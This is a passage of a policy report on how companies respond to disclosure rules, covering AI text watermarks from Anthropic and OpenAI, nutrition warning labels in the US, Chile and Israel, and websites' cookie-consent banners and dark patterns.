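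That looks like a Brussels effect, and the result for smaller sites fits this explanation, since small publishers are less able to pay for two versions. But there are other possible explanations. Some owners outside the EU may have wrongly believed that the law covered them, and some suppliers of web technology may have changed their products for all customers at once. In the second case, the supplier made the decision about versions for the website's owner. AI is similar because a few providers supply the models that thousands of other companies build on.

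The two studies' combined results resemble the worked example. Changes that visitors couldn't see spread beyond the EU, while global sites varied their visible notices. The match is only suggestive because the studies' samples and methods differ so much.

### Leaving, or arriving late

In the example, leaving A costs about ten times as much as complying, so a company would leave only if its profit there were tiny or the legal risk enormous. Some American newspapers made only tiny profits from European readers. When the GDPR took effect in May 2018, the *Los Angeles Times*, the *Chicago Tribune* and hundreds of smaller American news sites blocked visitors from the EU.

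Delay is much cheaper than withdrawal. Staying out of A for a month would cost the company in the example about €8 million, and AI companies have often launched late in the EU:

- **Google** opened its chatbot Bard to more than 180 countries in May 2023 but left out the EU until July. In between, Ireland's data protection regulator said that Google had not given it enough information about privacy.
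- **Apple** said in June 2024 that it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features from EU customers, because the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, might force it to weaken security. The features reached iPhones there in spring 2025.
- **Meta** said in July 2024 that it would not release its coming models that handle images as well as text in the EU, because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable.

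Companies have reasons to blame regulation even when it isn't the main cause. Blaming it for a delay gives customers a grievance against the regulator and can hide an unfinished product or a shortage of computing power. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, read Apple's announcement of a delay as an admission that the features would restrict competition. From October 2024, Apple did offer the features in the EU on Macs, whose operating system the EU had not designated under the Digital Markets Act. That suggests the law influenced the decision, but it doesn't settle whether Apple feared the law or wanted to put pressure on its enforcers.

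Meta planned to release its models in Britain, whose data protection law was almost identical to the EU's, so the wording of the law can't explain why Meta treated the two markets differently. It may have expected British regulators to be more accommodating. None of these three cases was mainly about a duty to label AI output. They show that AI companies will delay a launch over privacy or competition law, where the risk can threaten the whole product, but a watermark is a much smaller burden.

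Job adverts are a closer parallel. Since January 2021, Colorado has required employers with at least one worker there to give the pay in their job adverts, including adverts for remote jobs that could be done from Colorado. Some employers responded by advertising remote jobs open to people anywhere in the United States except Colorado. Employers can't easily run a separate version for Colorado because the same online advert reaches all fifty states, so complying there meant telling every applicant, rival and current employee what the job paid. By excluding Colorado, these employers lost access to less than 2% of the American population.

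Employers often exclude states from remote jobs for innocent reasons, such as the cost of registering for payroll tax there. Those reasons can't easily explain adverts that excluded only Colorado, first appeared when the law took effect, and came from companies that already had staff in the state. This is the clearest case here of a company using exit to avoid disclosure. The tactic failed legally, because the state's labour department said in July 2021 that an employer with staff in Colorado had to publish pay even if its advert turned Coloradans away. New York City, California and Washington State then passed similar laws, which took effect in late 2022 and early 2023, and an employer that wanted to avoid them all would have lost a large share of its applicants.

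### Claude's text watermark

The clearest AI example of one version for every market comes from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. In August 2026 it announced that text from its new models would carry a watermark. Euronews' *EU rules force Anthropic to expose AI writing worldwide* (2026) presented the change as EU law reaching users everywhere. According to *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026), the watermark is on by default and users can't turn it off.

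Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* confirms that the marks apply in every market where the company offers Claude. They cover its own apps, the developer API, and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic adds the watermark at the model level, so it appears in text from any of these products. It has also added the watermark to several models released before August, as the EU's code of practice on marking AI content requires.

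Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives compliance with the AI Act as the reason for the watermark, and says it applies worldwide because "we don't yet have a durable way to scope it by region". In the terms of the worked example, a second version was too expensive or did not yet exist. Anthropic also said it would keep evaluating other approaches, so the worldwide watermark may not last. *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude’s Text*, by the American law firm Barnes & Thornburg, links the change to new rules in both Europe and California, but only the European rules cover text.

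Limiting a watermark to one region is difficult. Suppose an American software company uses Claude to write emails for its clients, some of whom have customers in Dublin. Anthropic knows the software company's address but not where people will read the emails. The Act can apply to emails read in Dublin, so switching off the watermark for American accounts would leave some legal risk.

The watermark also marks more text than the EU requires. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, points out that it can mark text Claude has only proofread, which the Act exempts. Anthropic replies in effect that proofreading leaves the model few words to choose, so the watermark may be too faint to detect. But the company confirms that translations carry the watermark and that code comments can, though the European Commission's guidelines exclude both from the marking duty. A model-level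 watermark can't easily be limited to essays and left out of exempt translations, so Anthropic would need something like a second version for each exemption as well as for each region.

### OpenAI's regional version

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, signed the same EU code, but said on 5 October 2026 that it would roll out text watermarks over the following weeks to eligible users of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU only. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that API customers in any country can switch the watermark on, but that it is off by default. OpenAI said that this lets them decide how watermarking fits their own obligations. A customer that builds a product on the API may itself be responsible for marking the text, so whether text that reaches EU readers through such products is marked depends partly on thousands of separate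 decisions.

OpenAI's choice shows that a regional version is feasible, at least for consumer accounts, where the company deals directly with the user. Anthropic's explanation may still have been true, since OpenAI announced its approach almost two months later and avoided the hardest part of the problem by leaving the decision to API customers.

The two companies may also expect to lose different amounts by labelling text outside the EU. OpenAI says it chose the regional approach because it gives "room to learn from real-world use and feedback", and its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. OpenAI had already built a text watermark by 2024 and decided not to release it. According to Nemecek and colleagues, its objections included how many people a detector would wrongly accuse and the burden on non-native speakers,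 who rely more on AI to write. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that year that nearly 30% of the ChatGPT users in a company survey said they would use it less if it added watermarks and a rival didn't. In market C, where customers can go elsewhere, a company that labels its text risks losing users like these, though people often say they will leave a service and then stay.

Restricting the watermark to the EU limits the Brussels effect, though it is not gaming in itself. For images, which California's law also covers, OpenAI uses both signed metadata and a watermark in ChatGPT, Codex and its API.

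### How Claude's customers reacted

Anthropic's users objected. Nemecek and colleagues describe online discussions with thousands of participants, who complained that the watermark would make text, especially code, worse and that it might secretly identify them. Some said it was too easy to remove, while others said nobody could escape it. Within a week, a tool that claimed to remove the watermark had collected more than ten thousand stars (a kind of bookmark) on the software site GitHub, although no one had published evidence that the tool worked.

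Gizmodo's *Anthropic Explains Its Watermark System as Some Claude Users Loudly Revolt* quotes a subscriber asking why someone who isn't an EU citizen should have to watermark work from a paid account. Others posted that they had cancelled their subscriptions. Some admitted they didn't want clients or teachers to find out that AI had done the work. By design, a marking rule inconveniences these people most. The developer Reece (2026), writing about OpenAI's announcement, called the idea largely misguided and hoped it would not expand.

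These complaints are poor evidence of lost business. People who announce on social media that they are leaving are a small and unusual sample, and some who cancelled in the same week gave an unrelated newspaper story about the chief executive's family as their reason. Anthropic told Business Insider that cancellations had not risen since the announcement, though it has an interest in saying so. Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* also found no sign of a material loss of customers.

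The fear that watermarks make text worse also seems exaggerated. Nemecek and colleagues tested the published version of the technique that Anthropic adapted on two models whose weights anyone can download. For prose, the watermark changed measured quality no more than rerunning the model with a different random seed did. For code, it lowered correctness by up to three percentage points on one model and had no measurable effect on the other. Claude may behave differently, and outsiders can't yet check its watermark. If the results carry over, the main drawback of marking text outside the EU is that customers dislike the mark, as they do visible labels, even though readers can't see it.

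Anthropic made its statement about cancellations in mid-August, when it was telling customers that other major developers would add watermarks too. Since October, a Claude subscriber in Texas who dislikes watermarks has been able to switch to ChatGPT, which doesn't add them there by default. That makes a worldwide watermark more expensive for Anthropic than at launch and gives it a stronger reason to pay for a regional version. In early November, Anthropic still stated on its help page that marks would apply worldwide.

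## How did food companies respond to nutrition labels?

Nutrition labels are the best-measured example of companies adapting to a disclosure rule, because researchers can compare recipes from before and after the rule took effect. Many of these rules set a threshold, such as a sugar level above which a food must carry a warning. A small recipe change can therefore help a company a lot if its product is just over the threshold, but not at all if the product is far over it. Once a product is below the threshold, the label gives its maker no reason to reduce the sugar further.

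### Trans fat that rounds to zero

Trans fat raises the risk of heart disease, and most of it used to come from partially hydrogenated oils, which manufacturers liked because they are cheap and keep well. Since 2006 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has required packaged foods to list trans fat, but its rules have companies round any amount below 0.5 grams per serving down to 0. Someone who eats five servings of a snack with 0.4 grams in each has eaten 2 grams, though the label shows 0. The World Health Organization recommends that an adult who eats 2,000 calories a day eat no more than about 2.2 grams of trans fat a day.

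If the snack had 0.5 grams of trans fat per serving, five servings would contain 2.5 grams and the label would show 0.5. Cutting the trans fat by a fifth, to 0.4 grams per serving, would change the figure on the label to 0.

*Prevalence of Partially Hydrogenated Oils in US Packaged Foods, 2012* (Clapp, Curtis and colleagues, 2014) measured how often this rounding let products containing partially hydrogenated oil declare 0 grams of trans fat. American ingredient lists must name the oil if a product contains any amount of it, so the researchers could compare the ingredients with the declared trans fat. Of 4,340 top-selling products, 391 (9%) contained the oil, and 330 of those (84%) declared 0 grams of trans fat. Among cookies, 76 of 218 products contained it, and 68 of the 76 declared zero. Every food category also had comparable products without the oil, so manufacturers could evidently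 do without it, though perhaps at a higher cost.

These figures don't show that companies aimed for 0.4 grams. An ingredient list doesn't give amounts, so a product that declared zero might have contained a trace or almost half a gram. The companies were also following the rule, which required them to write 0, but the label misled shoppers whether or not any company intended it to.

Checking a trans fat claim against the ingredient list works only where the list is specific. *Trans Fat Labeling Information on Brazilian Packaged Foods* reports that over 90% of 11,434 products in Brazil declared zero or insignificant trans fat. Of all the products, 4.1% listed a known source of trans fat, and another 14.6% listed only vague ingredients that might or might not contain it.

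American regulators eventually stopped relying on the label. In 2015 the FDA decided that partially hydrogenated oils were no longer "generally recognized as safe" and gave most manufacturers until June 2018 to stop using them. The EU also limited industrial trans fat directly. *Assessment of the Presence of Partially Hydrogenated Oils (PHOs)* (Jasińska-Melon, Mojska and colleagues, 2025) examined Polish food before and after the EU limit. The American rounding rule is still in force, but it matters much less now that the main source of trans fat is gone.

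### Chile's warning labels

In June 2016, Chile became the first country to require black warning labels on the front of all packaged foods high in sugar, calories, salt or saturated fat. Solid foods needed a warning if they had more than 22.5 grams of sugar or 350 calories per 100 grams, and the limits became stricter in 2018 and 2019. Companies could not sell products with a warning in schools or advertise them to children under 14. Kellogg's had to remove the cartoon tiger from its Zucaritas cereal, the Latin American version of Frosted Flakes.

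Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023), in *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, studied breakfast cereals, about 60% of which received at least one warning. They used data on every transaction at Walmart's Chilean stores from May 2015 to March 2018, followed 524,000 regular customers, and had nutrition tables for 94 cereals from before and after the law. They also asked 1,500 people in Argentina how much sugar and how many calories they thought each cereal contained. They ran this survey in Argentina, which had no warning labels at the time, because Chileans had already seen the labels.

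Sales of cereals with warnings fell by 26.4% relative to cereals without. This overstates the loss to labelled cereals because it also counts any sales that unlabelled cereals gained. If every lost sale went to an unlabelled cereal, a 26% gap could consist of a 13% fall for labelled cereals and a 13% rise for unlabelled ones. The fall was largest for cereals that shoppers had wrongly believed to be low in calories. These lost about 40% relative to unlabelled cereals, and the loss lasted. Sales of cereals that shoppers already knew to be fattening recovered within six months.

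Manufacturers changed their recipes. In 2016, 55 cereals were over the calorie limit. By 2018, 13 of them had dropped below it, and eight of those ended up right at it. Of the 27 cereals over the sugar limit, nine dropped below it, and six of those had between 20 and 22.5 grams of sugar. Average sugar across the market, weighted by earlier sales, fell by 11.5%, and average calories fell by 2.8%.

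The cost of changing a recipe explains why companies changed some cereals and not others. The study's model assumes that this cost rises with the square of the distance from the original recipe. For cereals that companies brought under the sugar limit, removing the first gram of sugar costs an estimated 0.15 cents per 100 grams of cereal on average. Removing two grams costs 0.6 cents, or about 1% of the average price, while removing ten costs 15 cents, or nearly a quarter of it. Companies are therefore much more likely to change a cereal with 24 grams of sugar than one with 35.

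*Beyond Consumer Switching* (Alé-Chilet and Moshary, 2022) found the same bunching in different sales data. According to *To Encourage Healthy Eating, Make It about Rebellion*, a summary from Moshary's business school, Chicago Booth, 13% of the cereal market was below the calorie line just before the law and 28% just after. Calories in the cereal that people bought fell by 4%. The researchers attributed somewhat more than half of that fall to new recipes and the rest to people choosing different cereals.

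The two teams agree on recipes, but researchers disagree about prices. Barahona and colleagues found that cereals with warnings became 5.5% cheaper relative to those without. Pachali et al. (2022), in *How Do Nutritional Warning Labels Affect Prices*, used household purchase data and found that prices of labelled cereals rose. Both findings are plausible. A company might cut the price of a labelled cereal to win back customers, or raise it because the remaining customers least want to switch.

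### Did shoppers benefit?

Barahona and colleagues also estimated the law's value to shoppers in dollars, counting the taste, price and health effects of the cereal they bought. If manufacturers had not responded to the warnings, the average customer would have gained $0.27 a year. Letting companies change their prices reduced this to $0.25, and letting them change their recipes as well raised it to $0.46, about 1.8% of what customers spent on cereal. By this estimate, the companies' efforts to avoid the warning made the law 70% more valuable to shoppers than if companies had done nothing.

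The estimate depends on the new recipes tasting the same as the old ones and on whatever replaced the sugar being harmless. Product managers at the two largest cereal companies told the researchers that keeping the taste the same was their explicit goal and that they used blind tests to check it. Of the 17 reformulated cereals with ingredient data, 47% had started to use maltitol, 35% stevia and 29% sucralose, with some using more than one. If these sweeteners turn out to harm health, the gain from reformulation could shrink or disappear.

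Drinks changed in a similar way. *Did the sweetness of beverages change* (Rebolledo, Bercholz and colleagues, 2022) reports that Chilean drinks contained less sugar and more sweeteners after the law. The Global Food Research Program's *Nutrient warning labels yield healthier food supply for Chile* adds that the drinks people bought were just as sweet overall. The law succeeded in getting Chileans to consume less sugar, but it did not reduce children's taste for very sweet drinks, as some lawmakers may have hoped it would. Mexico, which adopted similar warnings in 2020, added a notice for products that contain sweeteners.

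### Is landing just below the line gaming?

There is strong evidence that companies aim to get under the limits that trigger warning labels, and the best of it comes from Israel, which copied Chile's approach in January 2020. *Strategic Adaptation to Future Demand Shifts* (Avishay-Rizi and Reshef, 2025) uses photographs of food packages that research assistants took over more than three years, starting long before the labels appeared. It compares Israeli companies, which depend on the Israeli market, with international producers, which mostly don't. Of 1,007 Israeli products that were due for a warning, 137 had dropped below at least one limit by 2020, compared with only seven of 554 international products.

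| Products over a limit before the rule | Share that moved below it |
|---|---|
| Chile, yogurts | Nearly all |
| Chile, cereals over the sugar limit | 33% |
| Chile, cereals over the calorie limit | 24% |
| Chile, cookies | 5% |
| Israel, products of Israeli companies | 14% |
| Israel, products of international companies | 1% |

Israeli manufacturers focused on reformulating products just over the threshold for a warning label, and typically removed only as much sugar, salt or fat as they needed to avoid the label. They also chose the categories where warnings would later cost them most, and larger companies chose more accurately. This can't be an accident or a misunderstanding. Unlike Chile, Israel doesn't restrict the advertising of labelled foods, so the warning alone is enough to produce this behaviour.

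Deliberately avoiding a label is only gaming if it defeats the purpose of the rule, and Chile's law had two purposes. One was to improve what people eat. Changing the recipe serves that purpose, because a child who eats the same brand as before now gets less sugar without anyone reading the package. *Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and colleagues, 2025) extended the Walmart analysis from cereal to all food and found that customers bought 9% less sugar and 6% fewer calories per dollar. New recipes account for part of that fall. The Global Food Research Program, which has supported laws like Chile's, reports that the share of products that would need a warning fell from 71% before the law to 53% in 2020.

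The labels were also meant to help shoppers tell healthier food from less healthy food, and bunching makes them somewhat worse at this. A cereal with 349 calories per 100 grams carries no warning and one with 351 does, though the difference is too small to affect anyone's health. Interviews in Chile suggested that shoppers didn't realise manufacturers were stopping just short of the limits. As more sweet cereals lost their warnings, the average unlabelled cereal became sweeter. In the welfare model, this more than offset the benefit of removing sugar from individual cereals, and the overall gain came from calories instead.

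Alé-Chilet and Moshary illustrate the problem by imagining that Kellogg's cuts the sugar in Froot Loops from 12 grams per serving to 9. Someone who switches to the new Froot Loops from Frosted Flakes, with 10 grams, eats less sugar, but someone who switches from Cheerios, which they put at 0 grams, eats a lot more.

On balance, the Chilean evidence favours the view that the law worked, at least for calories, because the real changes to products outweighed the misleading effect of the labels. The American trans-fat label was different because a product could contain trans fat and still show zero. A company that cut the trans fat in a recipe from 0.5 grams to 0.4 to reach that zero would have removed very little fat, and the label would no longer show the 0.4 grams that remained.

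Where the regulator sets the limit also matters. In a version of the cereal model that covered only sugar, a regulator who expected no response from manufacturers would set the limit at 16.5 grams per 100 grams, where the warning is most informative to shoppers. A regulator who expected manufacturers to cut sugar to get under the limit would set it at 8.5 grams and increase the gain to shoppers by 20%. Chile's sugar limit for solid food fell from 22.5 grams to 15 and then to 10, and Barahona and colleagues (2025) found products bunching at each new limit, but only where the change was cheap.

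Companies' responses depended on the food. A yogurt maker can replace sugar with a sweetener, but sugar also gives a cookie its bulk, and a cookie without it may crumble. Soft drinks are easier to reformulate, and in September 2017 Coca-Cola changed regular Fanta and Sprite in Chile enough to remove their sugar warnings. A single limit for all solid foods didn't help shoppers choose between products in many aisles, because categories that made up 59% of spending had warnings on virtually everything or on nothing.

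### What happened when America made labels compulsory

Two decades earlier, the United States had introduced a disclosure rule without a warning threshold. The Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 made the previously voluntary nutrition panel compulsory on most packaged foods from 1994. This change from voluntary to compulsory labelling is a direct test of whether unravelling happens in practice.

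*The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) found that voluntary labelling gave shoppers partial information about the fat in salad dressings. Before the US Nutrition Labeling and Education Act, every low-fat dressing had a nutrition label and most of the fattier ones didn't. Shoppers could guess that an unlabelled dressing was fatty, but not how fatty, because those dressings varied a lot. When labels became compulsory, the fattest dressings lost a significant share of their sales, which suggests that the labels gave shoppers new information.

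The same Act also stopped some companies from disclosing useful information. It banned health claims on foods with more than a set amount of total fat, which ruled out every cooking oil, since oil is pure fat. Before the ban, makers of canola and olive oil had advertised that their products were low in saturated fat, the kind most closely linked to heart disease. Mathios's *The Importance of Nutrition Labeling and Health Claim Regulation on Product Choice* compared sales in 20 New York State supermarkets before and after the rule took effect in May 1993. Shoppers moved towards oils with more saturated fat, even though nearly all the bottles had carried a nutrition panel throughout. The result should be treated with caution, because the stores were fairly upmarket and the data cover only two sample weeks before the change. The study also doesn't establish whether people used less oil overall,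 as supporters of the ban wanted.

In a 2012 paper in *Marketing Science*, Christine Moorman, Rosellina Ferraro and Joel Huber compared brands that had to carry the new panel with products that didn't, and found that the nutritional quality of the labelled brands fell on average. They attributed this to many shoppers' belief that healthy food tastes worse, which gave companies reason to compete on taste. The opposite happened in Chile. The American panel was a table of numbers on the back of the package, with no threshold that a company could meet to remove a warning. A company that cut the fat in its biscuits from 9 grams to 8 risked making them taste worse for a change that few customers would notice.

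Labelling rules can change which companies compete as well as what they sell. INFORMS's *Study Finds New Nutrition Labels Inadvertently Hurt Competition in Food Industry* (2005) describes earlier work by Moorman's team, which found that more companies with small market shares left food categories after the Act took effect. Market leaders also gained a larger advantage in distribution. Bigger companies coped better in Israel too, so a rule that leaves room for clever adaptation may favour companies that can afford it.

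### Labels that companies can decline to use

Voluntary schemes let a company avoid a bad label without changing its products. Australia and New Zealand introduced Health Star Ratings in 2014, which score packaged food from half a star to five stars. Researchers at the George Institute for Global Health in Sydney found that 28% of eligible Australian products displayed the rating by 2017, and about three-quarters of those showed three stars or more. The products without stars would have scored lower on average, as with the salad dressings before 1994.

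Some companies also used the scheme's rules in their own favour. Nestlé displayed 4.5 stars on its chocolate drink powder Milo by rating it as made with skimmed milk. The powder alone would have earned 1.5 stars. After years of complaints from consumer groups, Nestlé removed the stars in 2018, and governments later tightened the rule on rating food as prepared. Makers of soft drinks and sweets could display an energy figure instead of stars until governments withdrew that option.

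Ministers set uptake targets of 50% of intended products by November 2023, 60% by November 2024 and 70% by November 2025. At the first deadline, uptake was about 32% in Australia and 30% in New Zealand. In 2024, ministers asked the two countries' joint food standards agency to start preparing for a possible compulsory scheme, and in November 2025 uptake was still far below 70%. Low uptake doesn't prove that companies were hiding bad scores, because redesigning packages costs money and some small producers see no benefit. But those reasons don't explain why uptake was higher among products that scored well.

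France adopted Nutri-Score in 2017, and several other European countries later joined. The label grades food from a green A to a red E. A company that signs up has to put the grade on every product sold under the brand it registers, so it can't label only its highest-scoring yogurts. But it can leave the scheme or keep a whole brand out of it.

Nutri-Score's scientists then revised the formula to be stricter on sugar, salt and sweetened drinks. Germany, Belgium and others began to apply the new version in January 2024. France followed in March 2025 with a two-year transition, so some French packages still carry letters from the old formula. The revision counted drinkable yogurts as drinks, which lowered many from an A or B to a D or E. In September 2024 Danone, one of the first companies to support Nutri-Score, announced that it would remove the letters from its drinkable dairy and plant-based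 products. It argued that being drinkable doesn't make a yogurt a soft drink.

Danone had printed the letters for years and understood the scheme well, so cost and technical difficulty can't explain the decision. It may sincerely have thought the new category was wrong, and a nutritionist could make that case. But a company that leaves the scheme only when its grade falls withholds the information when shoppers would most want it.

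Other withdrawals are harder to interpret. The Swiss supermarket chain Migros said in 2024 that it would drop Nutri-Score because the cost was out of proportion to the benefit, and Nestlé later decided to remove it from its Swiss brands. EU food law lets national governments recommend a front-of-package label but not require one, and the European Commission has not produced the compulsory EU-wide label it promised for 2022. Natalia Rebolledo, who led the Chilean study for the Global Food Research Program, says voluntary labels have changed recipes very little. Companies with bad scores don't have to show them, so they have little to gain from improving them.

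### What carries over to AI labels

Some of this should apply to AI. Companies will probably respond most where a label would surprise their customers, as labels did on cereals that people thought were healthy. An "AI-generated" label may therefore hurt a publisher more on a news site's photograph than on a fantasy landscape. International food companies rarely changed a recipe for Israel alone, which suggests that a small country with its own marking rule will get whatever AI companies already build for larger markets. Large AI companies will be better than small ones at working out exactly what a rule allows.

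The main difference is that a laboratory can measure how much sugar a cereal contains without relying on the manufacturer, but no test can show how much of an article AI wrote. If a reporter asks a chatbot for an outline, writes the article herself and accepts 20 suggested edits, reasonable people would disagree about whether AI generated it. Researchers caught the cereal makers by plotting how close they came to the threshold, which isn't possible for AI use if nobody can measure it.

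AI rules also have cutoffs, such as the EU's exception for text under human review. A publisher can avoid the label by adding an editor, much as a cereal company can by removing two grams of sugar. Removing the sugar changes the cereal, but if the editor only clicks "approve", readers get the same text without the label.

Chile wanted people to eat less sugar, so a company that cut sugar to avoid the warning could also serve the law's purpose. Avoiding a label will often be harder to defend for AI. The AI marking laws are mostly meant to inform people about AI content, not to reduce it, so the public gains nothing when a company escapes the label without making its content more reliable.

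## How did websites respond to cookie-consent rules?

Websites use cookie banners to ask European visitors for permission to track them. These banners resemble AI labels more closely than cereal packets do, because the company designs the banner itself and outsiders can see the banner far more easily than what happens behind it. A Chilean cereal maker had to change its recipe to remove a warning, but a website can show a lawful-looking banner and keep tracking visitors.

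### What the law asks for, and why sites want a yes

A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser. Some cookies keep a visitor logged in or save a shopping basket. Others let advertising companies recognise the same browser on thousands of sites and build a profile of its owner. Since a 2009 amendment, the EU's ePrivacy Directive has required websites to get consent before they store or read anything the service doesn't strictly need. The GDPR requires this consent to be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and expressed through a clear action, so silence doesn't count. People must be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it, and most national regulators infer that refusing must be as easy as accepting.

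Advertisers usually pay more to reach people whose interests they know, so sites funded by adverts have a reason to seek consent to tracking. If a site gets a million visits a month and earns one euro cent more from each visit with tracking, a banner design that raises the consent rate by 22 percentage points brings in another €2,200 a month. The owner only has to change a setting.

### Hiding the refuse button

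*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which forty people in the United States installed a browser extension that added consent notices to the sites they visited in daily life. Some notices had "accept all" and "reject all" on the first page, and others had only "accept all". Removing the reject button raised consent by 22 percentage points when the notice blocked the page and by 23 when it was a banner that visitors could ignore. In 93% of cases people never went beyond the first page, so few would have seen a reject button on the second. The participants were mostly young and university-educated, and the researchers thought that less knowledgeable people would cope worse.

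The same team had crawled the 10,000 most popular sites in the UK in September 2019 and collected 680 banners from five suppliers. Half had no "reject all" button anywhere. Only 12.6% let visitors refuse everything in as few clicks as it took to accept.

*Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance* (Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger crawl, covering 97,090 sites popular in Europe. Its software could find any make of cookie banner, click through the options and record the cookies the site then set. Of 33,431 banners with an accept button, 56.7% had no matching refuse button.

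### Pre-ticked boxes, colour and wording

The GDPR explicitly rules out pre-ticked boxes as consent, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in October 2019 that the previous law hadn't allowed them either. *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) reports a field experiment that shows why they appeal to websites. Over four months, the team showed different notices to 82,890 visitors to a German e-commerce site. When the notice had a pre-ticked box for each type of cookie or each advertising partner, about 30% of mobile visitors and 10% of desktop visitors accepted everything. When the boxes started empty, fewer than 0.1% did.

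Cookiebot, which sells cookie-consent banners, gave the researchers its records of about three million decisions on 2,000 sites. Visitors accepted all cookies in 98.8% of decisions when the boxes were ticked by default, compared with 5.6% when they were empty. Site owners chose their own designs, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, but it covers many kinds of site. In the UK crawl, 56.2% of banners had optional boxes already ticked.

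On notices with only an "Accept" button, highlighting the button in colour raised the share of mobile visitors who clicked it from 39.2% to 50.8%, and of desktop visitors from 21.1% to 26.9%. Position can matter more than colour. Notices in the bottom left corner got a response from 37.1% of visitors, compared with 2.9% for bars across the top of the screen. Utz and colleagues found that replacing "uses cookies" with "collects your data" made only a small difference, and that a link to the privacy policy made no significant difference.

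Bouhoula and colleagues found unequal buttons on 67.7% of the 16,122 notices that had both accept and reject buttons on the first page. Their software treated any marked difference in colour or text as favouring acceptance, which will sometimes be wrong. *Circumvention by design* (Soe, Nordberg and colleagues, 2020) found at least one dark pattern, a design that steers people towards a choice, in 297 of 300 notices on news sites. Human coders judged these notices, and they agreed with one another only moderately well.

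### Tracking before a choice, or despite a refusal

Some sites assume that visitors consent. In a 2020 study by Nouwens and colleagues, a third of the banners counted something other than clicking "accept" as consent, such as scrolling, closing the notice or arriving on the page.

*Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* (Célestin Matte, Nataliia Bielova and Cristiana Santos, 2020) examined sites that used a framework from IAB Europe, the online advertising industry's trade body. Under this framework, a banner stores the visitor's answer as a coded record that advertisers can read. On about 10% of 1,426 sites, the banner recorded a yes before the visitor had answered. In a more detailed test of 560 sites, 54% had at least one suspected violation, and on 27 sites, about 5%, the banner recorded a yes after the visitor had refused. In *Not every cookie banner respects the user's choice*, an interview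 on the site of CNIL, the French data protection regulator, the researchers explained that a premature yes could cover hundreds of advertisers at once.

Compliance looks much worse when measured by the cookies that sites set. Bouhoula and colleagues' crawler clicked "reject" on 16,231 sites that offered it, and 65.4% of them still set cookies for advertising or analytics. Of 48,843 sites with a banner, 73.4% set such cookies before the crawler clicked anything. About a sixth of the sites that ignored a refusal claimed a "legitimate interest" in tracking, which the GDPR recognises as a legal basis other than consent. A task force of EU regulators rejected that argument for cookies in January 2023.

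Popular sites were more likely to show a required cookie notice but also more likely to ignore refusals, so judging compliance by notices alone would wrongly suggest that they complied better. Among the 1,000 most popular sites in each country, 24% of those that needed a notice had none, compared with 56% of sites at about rank 500,000. But the popular sites ignored 70% of refusals, compared with 57% for the lower-ranked sites.

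### Pay or consent

Some publishers now make visitors either accept tracking or pay to avoid it. On a news site, this may be a few euros a month. The Austrian newspaper *Der Standard* introduced this choice in 2018, and the practice spread mainly in Germany. *Legitimate Interest is the New Consent* (2023) reports 431 of these cookie paywalls among the million most popular websites, all using IAB Europe's framework. Stenwreth, Täng and Morel (2025), in *To Be or Not to Be (in the EU)*, identified 93 sites with a "double paywall", where visitors who accept tracking then meet another paywall.

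Publishers that ask readers to accept tracking or pay argue, reasonably, that nobody is entitled to free journalism. The legal questions are whether consent is freely given when refusing costs money, and whether the price reflects lost advertising revenue or is meant to deter people from refusing. Regulators have been stricter with large platforms than with newspapers. Meta adopted this "consent or pay" model for Facebook and Instagram in November 2023, charging €9.99 a month on the web. A year later it cut the price to €5.99 a month. The European Data Protection Board, which brings national regulators together, said in April 2024 that large platforms could not usually get valid consent by offering only a choice between tracking and payment. The European Commission fined Meta €200 million over the model in April 2025 under the Digital Markets Act. Meta then agreed to offer a free version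 with less personalised adverts from January 2026.

### Why the violation rates differ

The studies' headline figures range from 5% to 95%, and two more recent studies add to the spread. *A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners* (Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues, 2025) covered 254,148 sites in 31 countries. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) replayed archived copies of 11,364 European sites from 2018 to 2024 and tracked the 2,479 that had a banner throughout.

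| Study | Sites | What the researchers checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matte, Bielova and Santos, 2020 | 560 using IAB Europe's framework | The answer that the banner stored | 5% stored a yes after a refusal |
| Nouwens and colleagues, 2020 | 680 in the UK, five banner suppliers | Buttons and boxes | 11.8% met three minimum conditions |
| Bollinger and colleagues, 2022 | Almost 30,000, three suppliers | Cookies and their descriptions | 94.7% had a potential violation |
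| Bouhoula and colleagues, 2024 | 85,443, with any banner or none | Cookies after each click | 72.2% had a potential violation |
| Nouwens and colleagues, 2025 | 254,148 in 31 countries | Buttons and boxes | 15% of banners met minimum conditions |
| Dimova and colleagues, 2026 | 2,479 archived sites | A refuse button on any page of the banner | 30.7% had one in 2024 |

Matte and colleagues found that 5% of sites using IAB Europe's framework ignored refusals. Bouhoula and colleagues repeated the test and got 81.9%. Much of the gap arises because Matte's team checked the answer the banner had stored, while Bouhoula's team counted cookies. Both results can be right, since a banner can record a refusal correctly while the site's advertising code sets cookies anyway.

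The number of checks also affects the share of sites found in violation, because a site is more likely to fail one of eight checks than one of three. Bollinger, Kubicek and colleagues, in *Automating Cookie Consent and GDPR Violation Detection*, looked for eight types of violation, including wrong descriptions of individual cookies. Bouhoula and colleagues pointed out that privacy law doesn't require such detailed descriptions, so the paper's 94.7% figure overstates how many sites broke the law.

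Of the sites with a refuse button, 65.4% ignored a refusal. The sites that did so made up about 12% of all the sites crawled, mainly because most of the others had no refuse button.

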